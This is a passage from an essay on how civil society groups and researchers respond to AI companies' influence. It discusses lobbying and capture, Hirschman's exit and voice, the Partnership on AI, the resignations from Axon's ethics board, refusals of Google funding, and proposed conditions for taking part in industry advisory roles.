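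Birhane and colleagues then applied this list to 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025. The events were the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of the patterns. The most common were "narrative capture", mainly claims that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

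These numbers show that journalists described a wide range of tactics, but they don't measure how well the tactics worked. Companies lobby hardest around major negotiations and summits, when reporters are watching for it, so articles from those weeks probably contain more instances than articles from an ordinary month. The count would also miss a private meeting that changed a law but never reached the press, and would include a slogan that changed nothing every time an article repeated it. The EU passed its AI Act after the negotiations in the sample, despite any lobbying around them.

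It is also unclear whether the most common pattern counts as capture. A company that says a rule would stifle innovation may be wrong, self-interested or correct, and its saying so doesn't show that any public body has started to serve it. Birhane and colleagues mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025. This is closer to capture because an official changed position, but she could have done so because of Europe's weak economic growth rather than because AI companies persuaded her.

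The sample also predates late 2026, when labs began asking for restrictions together. A list built around companies that call regulation red tape may miss companies that support it and then negotiate the details. To measure that kind of influence, researchers would have to compare successive drafts of a law and find out who asked for each change. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Adam's Law would be good places to start, since all three changed while companies were lobbying over AI regulation and then became binding rules.

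## Refusing, leaving, or taking part on conditions

An organisation that works with a lab, as Common Sense Media did with OpenAI, can also leave. If taking part gives a company credibility, leaving should remove some of it. In practice, the effect depends on whether anyone important notices the departure and on who takes the organisation's place.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. A customer who changes banks shows the old bank that something is wrong, but not what. One who writes to the manager instead can explain the problem, but the manager can ignore the letter.

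A complaint is harder to ignore if the person making it could leave. But when people do leave, complaints from those who stay may be weaker, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the state covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to improve the service.

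Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work but can also keep them in place too long. Hirschman discusses officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War and stayed. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them, while their presence suggested that the government had heard both sides. A critic on a company's ethics board risks being discounted in the same way while making the company look open to criticism.

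A nonprofit that leaves a coalition over facial recognition still has to live with facial recognition, unlike a customer who escapes a bad bank by leaving it. For such a group, leaving is mostly a stronger form of protest, and it achieves little unless the group gives its reasons publicly.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. Its letter was polite and set no terms for staying. It wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

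The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She said the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name all of them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership took positions only where it could have the most impact.

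Her examples are weak, since entering a contest requires very little of a large company and outsiders can't check a change at an unnamed company. But a year is a short time to judge a coalition of more than 100 members.

Access Now's resignation doesn't seem to have changed the Partnership on AI much. In 2025 the Partnership got 53% of its revenue from companies. It still listed Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI as members, along with the ACLU and the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers had urged their director in 2018 to leave the Partnership. Amnesty International, EFF and Human Rights Watch, which were members in 2020, were no longer listed. If they left quietly, the public learned even less from their departures than from Access Now's.

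Groups didn't have to leave to campaign, either. The ACLU, Amnesty and EFF all led or supported bans on facial recognition while they belonged to the Partnership. Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of the technology to American police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history and four months before Access Now resigned. Leaving mainly saved Access Now staff time and made its position more consistent, since it no longer lent its name to a coalition that wouldn't oppose a technology it wanted to ban.

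### The Axon ethics board

Axon, a company outside the AI labs, provides a better test because its advisers spent years trying to change it from within before they left. It makes body cameras and Tasers (electroshock weapons) for the police. Its AI ethics board had twelve members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board helped persuade Axon to keep facial recognition off its products, withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, and promote legislation on licence plate readers. Members also saw what Axon was considering building and could warn the public about it.

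In May 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise fire a gun. Later that month a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that Axon would develop the drones for schools and other public places, with constant camera surveillance. The board had never considered that use. Its former chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

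Nine members resigned on June 6. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one who resigned had supported it. Smith had ignored the board and proposed surveillance it had warned against for years, and this drove away even people open to the weapon.

Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned, MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The complaints had failed to stop the project that week, but the resignations, together with a wider outcry, seem to have done so. The former members then published a report, which the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* summarises, giving their reasons for opposing the trial and the safeguards they had wanted, including a rule that local legislators must approve the drones before police use them.

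But the effect faded. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council under one of its executive vice presidents. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that the old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones for the military and police. Axon was still exploring armed drones that September, though it had none for sale.

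Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025, about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that scan for about 7,000 people on watch lists, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The board's best-known success had lasted six years, including more than three years after most of its members left. Smith says that the technology has become much more accurate and that the trial is research rather than a product launch. Friedman wants Axon to publish its evaluations. Smith may be right about the accuracy, but he no longer has a board of independent critics who could confirm it.

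### Refusing Google's money

After Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell two months later, some researchers stopped taking money from the company. FAccT's executive committee suspended Google as a sponsor because keeping it "would not be in the best interests of the community", according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* (2021). DeepMind, which has the same parent company, remained a sponsor.

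The pattern continued in 2022. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) report in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* that the conference's steering committee rejected sponsorship from Google and Meta that year but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, a fifth of the year's total. They worry that the committee will reject only companies with recent bad publicity, even when other companies are much the same. About a quarter of the committee had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference.

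Refusing all company money would have cost the FAccT conference about $260,000 in 2022. It spent $190,000 on travel and accessibility grants that year, so cancelling all of them would still have left it about $70,000 short. The cuts would mostly have shut out students, activists and researchers from poorer countries, who are often critics of the industry.

Barocas and Hildebrandt list "conferring legitimacy" as one of the risks of sponsorship. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now says that accepting support does not imply endorsement. But under the same policy, a $75,000 sponsor gets its logo displayed at the venue and is thanked in the opening and closing remarks, which more people will notice than the disclaimer.

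Luke Stark, who studies AI ethics at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google in March 2021. He had applied because he thought Google was building a strong, perhaps industry-leading, ethics team. Gebru's team had therefore improved his opinion of the company, and her dismissal lowered it again. He said he would consider working with Google once its leaders had addressed the harm and committed to supporting critical research. A Google spokesperson said Stark was the first person to refuse any of more than 6,500 grants over 15 years, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*.

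In May 2021, three groups that support underrepresented AI researchers (Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP) jointly refused Google's sponsorship. The Next Web (2021) reported that they asked Google to protect research integrity and allow research critical of its products. Google had given Queer in AI $20,000 and Widening NLP $15,000 the previous year.

These sums were too small to matter to Google, but its reputation among researchers mattered because it recruits them. Google told its staff that it would change how it reviewed their research, and Jeff Dean said the company could regain trust by publishing more work, including on responsible AI. It didn't reinstate Gebru or Mitchell. The refusals probably contributed to the promised changes, but nearly 2,700 Google employees had also signed a protest letter, and managers may have worried more about the employees.

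### Two resignations in February 2026

Employees who leave a lab can withdraw their work as well as their names. In February 2026 the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI the same month and wrote in the New York Times that she had "deep reservations" about its strategy (Desmarais, 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel*). Her main objection was to the advertising OpenAI had just begun to test in ChatGPT.

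Neither resignation seems to have changed company policy. Later that month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though it had presumably been planning this for some time. Hitzig's warning was more useful to the public than Sharma's because it was specific enough for OpenAI to answer and for customers to judge. Sharma's was too broad for Anthropic to act on, even if its managers had wanted to.

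A resignation can still make information public. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, its head of alignment science publicly conceded that the company had no plan yet. But resignations leave a lab with fewer internal critics, and the people who stay are likely to be more comfortable with what it is doing.

### Why one refusal achieves little

A researcher who turns down a grant bears the whole cost, while any benefit goes to everyone. The company can offer the money to the next applicant. This is a collective action problem, in which researchers would do better if they all refused, but each has a reason not to go first. Stark said many researchers couldn't afford to do what he did. His own department had enough money without Google's.

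Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There’s no Fun in Funding*, a June 2026 essay by five academics in the Netherlands and Belgium, describe a refusal that achieved even less. A law professor they call Sarah declined to be the ethics adviser on a surveillance project because it conflicted with human rights. She later found that the project had won its grant with her name listed as ethics adviser. She wrote to the funding agency, which didn't reply, and the project went ahead. (The story draws on a real case.)

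It is hard for a field to withhold its approval from a lab when many institutes could give it, so refusal is most effective when few others could take the refuser's place. Suppose a lab needs one respected institute as a partner and ten are suitable. If each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even if each had a 95% chance of refusing, the lab would find a partner 40% of the time. That partner would probably be the institute least worried about the lab. If only two institutes were suitable, an 80% chance of refusal by each would leave the lab without a partner 64% of the time.

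People often justify accepting such work by saying that someone else would do it worse. Herzog and colleagues answer that this reasoning could justify taking part in almost anything. They want academics to decide together which work to refuse, so that each knows the others will refuse it too. They don't expect universities to take the lead, because universities need the income. The pressure would have to come from colleagues, which would put some strain on working relationships.

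The computer scientist Rediet Abebe, who refuses Google's money, gave another reason to treat funding as a collective matter. According to VentureBeat, she said on a panel at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, that one person might keep funding separate from their work, but that if many people take money from the same source, there will be "a communal shift" towards work that serves it.

The proposal wouldn't bind consultancies, which would gladly take the work. Academics would also struggle to agree on which work to refuse. Herzog and colleagues point out that computer scientists have long worked with the military, while scholars in the humanities mostly haven't. Departments could start with a conditional pledge. If 50 of them promised to refuse a certain kind of contract, but only once all 50 had signed, none would risk being the only one to lose money.

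Employees have other collective options, and *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) recommends petitions, walkouts and above all unions. A union lets people protest together without giving up their jobs, so it strengthens voice rather than being a form of exit.

Researchers cannot always withhold the credibility their work gives a company. In a comment under the essay, the philosopher Paula Boddington said she was watching a documentary about Silicon Valley when she saw her book on AI ethics on a coffee table in Anthropic's offices. She suspected someone had chosen it because it was a thick hardback with a serious-looking cover.

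### Paying for research without the companies

Researchers can refuse industry money more easily if they have another source. The AI Now Institute takes no money from companies. Neither does the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded in December 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. DAIR researchers didn't need a lab's permission to use satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes South African townships. But neither institute can examine an unreleased model unless a lab agrees, or afford to train a comparable one.

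A group can refuse a company's money and still associate with the company. AI Now, for example, is on the Partnership on AI's list of partners, where its name can still help the coalition look balanced.

Foundation money has its own problems, apart from the AI wealth behind some of it. Barocas and Hildebrandt note that foundations often invest in the companies whose sponsorship a conference is trying to avoid. They also think a mostly academic conference may have a duty not to compete for grants with civil society groups, which can't turn to industry instead. If FAccT had replaced its $260,000 from companies with foundation grants, some of that money might otherwise have gone to groups working directly with people harmed by AI.

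Taxes could raise much more than sponsorship. Times Higher Education reported that Magnus Rattray, who directed the University of Manchester's Data Science Institute, told a conference of European university leaders in 2019 that it would be "much better if big tech pays tax" and governments then funded ethics centres. Barocas and Hildebrandt describe sponsorship as a kind of tax on companies that contribute to the problems FAccT studies, but say it would be better to tax them for real and have independent, democratically governed bodies distribute the money. A 0.1% levy on a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, 27 times what FAccT raised from all its sponsors in 2022.

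Such a levy needs a law, which the companies would probably oppose, and a hostile government could later cut the research. The levy also doesn't give researchers access to company data. Rattray himself found it hard to imagine a national AI institute that didn't work with business, because companies hold so much of the data. A government could deal with this by making companies share data as well as pay.

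Governments can also give researchers computing power. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which offers academics computing time and other tools. Meredith Whittaker had objected to such plans in 2021. She argued that a public research cloud would probably rent its machines from the big technology companies, so a program meant to make researchers less dependent on those companies would pay them and train more academics to use their systems.

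This objection is strongest when the government rents computing power. If the government buys its own machines, it still enriches chipmakers, but no lab can cut off a researcher's access to them because it dislikes the findings.

| Alternative | What researchers give up in access | What they give up in scale |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation money | Unreleased models and private records, unless a lab agrees | Training large models, and often long-term funding |
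| Taxes on companies | The same, unless a law also requires companies to share data | Possibly little, if legislators pass a large enough tax |
| Public computing | The inner workings of models whose weights are secret | The newest and largest systems, which labs can usually outspend governments to build |

### Conditions for taking part

Refusing every invitation would have cost the public the concessions that Axon's board won. Someone who accepts one can reduce the risk of merely lending a name by asking for four things at the start:

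- **The right to publish.** The participant can publish findings and advice without the company's approval, and keep them somewhere the company doesn't control.
- **Power over a decision.** There is something specific that the company can't do without the participant's agreement, such as releasing a product.
- **A public record of dissent.** Votes and objections come out promptly, so that the company can't present its advisers' presence as their approval.
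- **A stated point of departure.** The participant says publicly, in advance, what would make them leave.

When participants say in advance what would make them leave, the threat of leaving gives them influence while they stay, because managers know beforehand which decisions would lead to a departure. Setting that limit early also guards against gradual compromise, since people who have spent years on a board may accept small disappointments one at a time that they would have refused all together.

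Axon's board met these conditions only in part:

| Condition | What the board had | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | Public reports, which Axon hosted | Axon's website no longer carried them in 2023 |
| Power over a decision | An advisory role and a promise of consultation | Smith ignored both the vote and the promise |
| Record of dissent | A report that members were starting to write | The public heard of the 8–4 vote only after Smith's announcement |
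| Point of departure | None that members cited when they left | Smith may not have expected most of the board to resign |

Prompt publication would have been the easiest remedy. If the board had announced its vote in May, reporters could have asked Smith on June 2 why he was going ahead with an armed drone after his own advisers had rejected a much smaller trial. It might also have worked for members to say in advance what would make them resign, since Axon halted the project once members left. But Smith was responding to a massacre and believed the drones could save lives, so he might have gone ahead even if members resigned.

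A veto over new weapons would have covered this case if Smith had respected it. He had already broken a commitment to consult the board, so the veto would have had to be in a contract that someone could enforce in court. Even that might not have kept facial recognition off the cameras in 2025, because board members can't use a veto after they resign. Ryan Calo, one of the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop", partly because ethical advice doesn't bind a company.

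Axon could also choose its next advisers. The new council advises on "a limited number of products per year", and The Markup did not find the council's reports or operating principles on Axon's website. A company that dislikes the four conditions can look for advisers who will accept terms like these. Academics would therefore do better to agree on conditions together, as Herzog and colleagues want them to do with refusals, than to negotiate each invitation separately.
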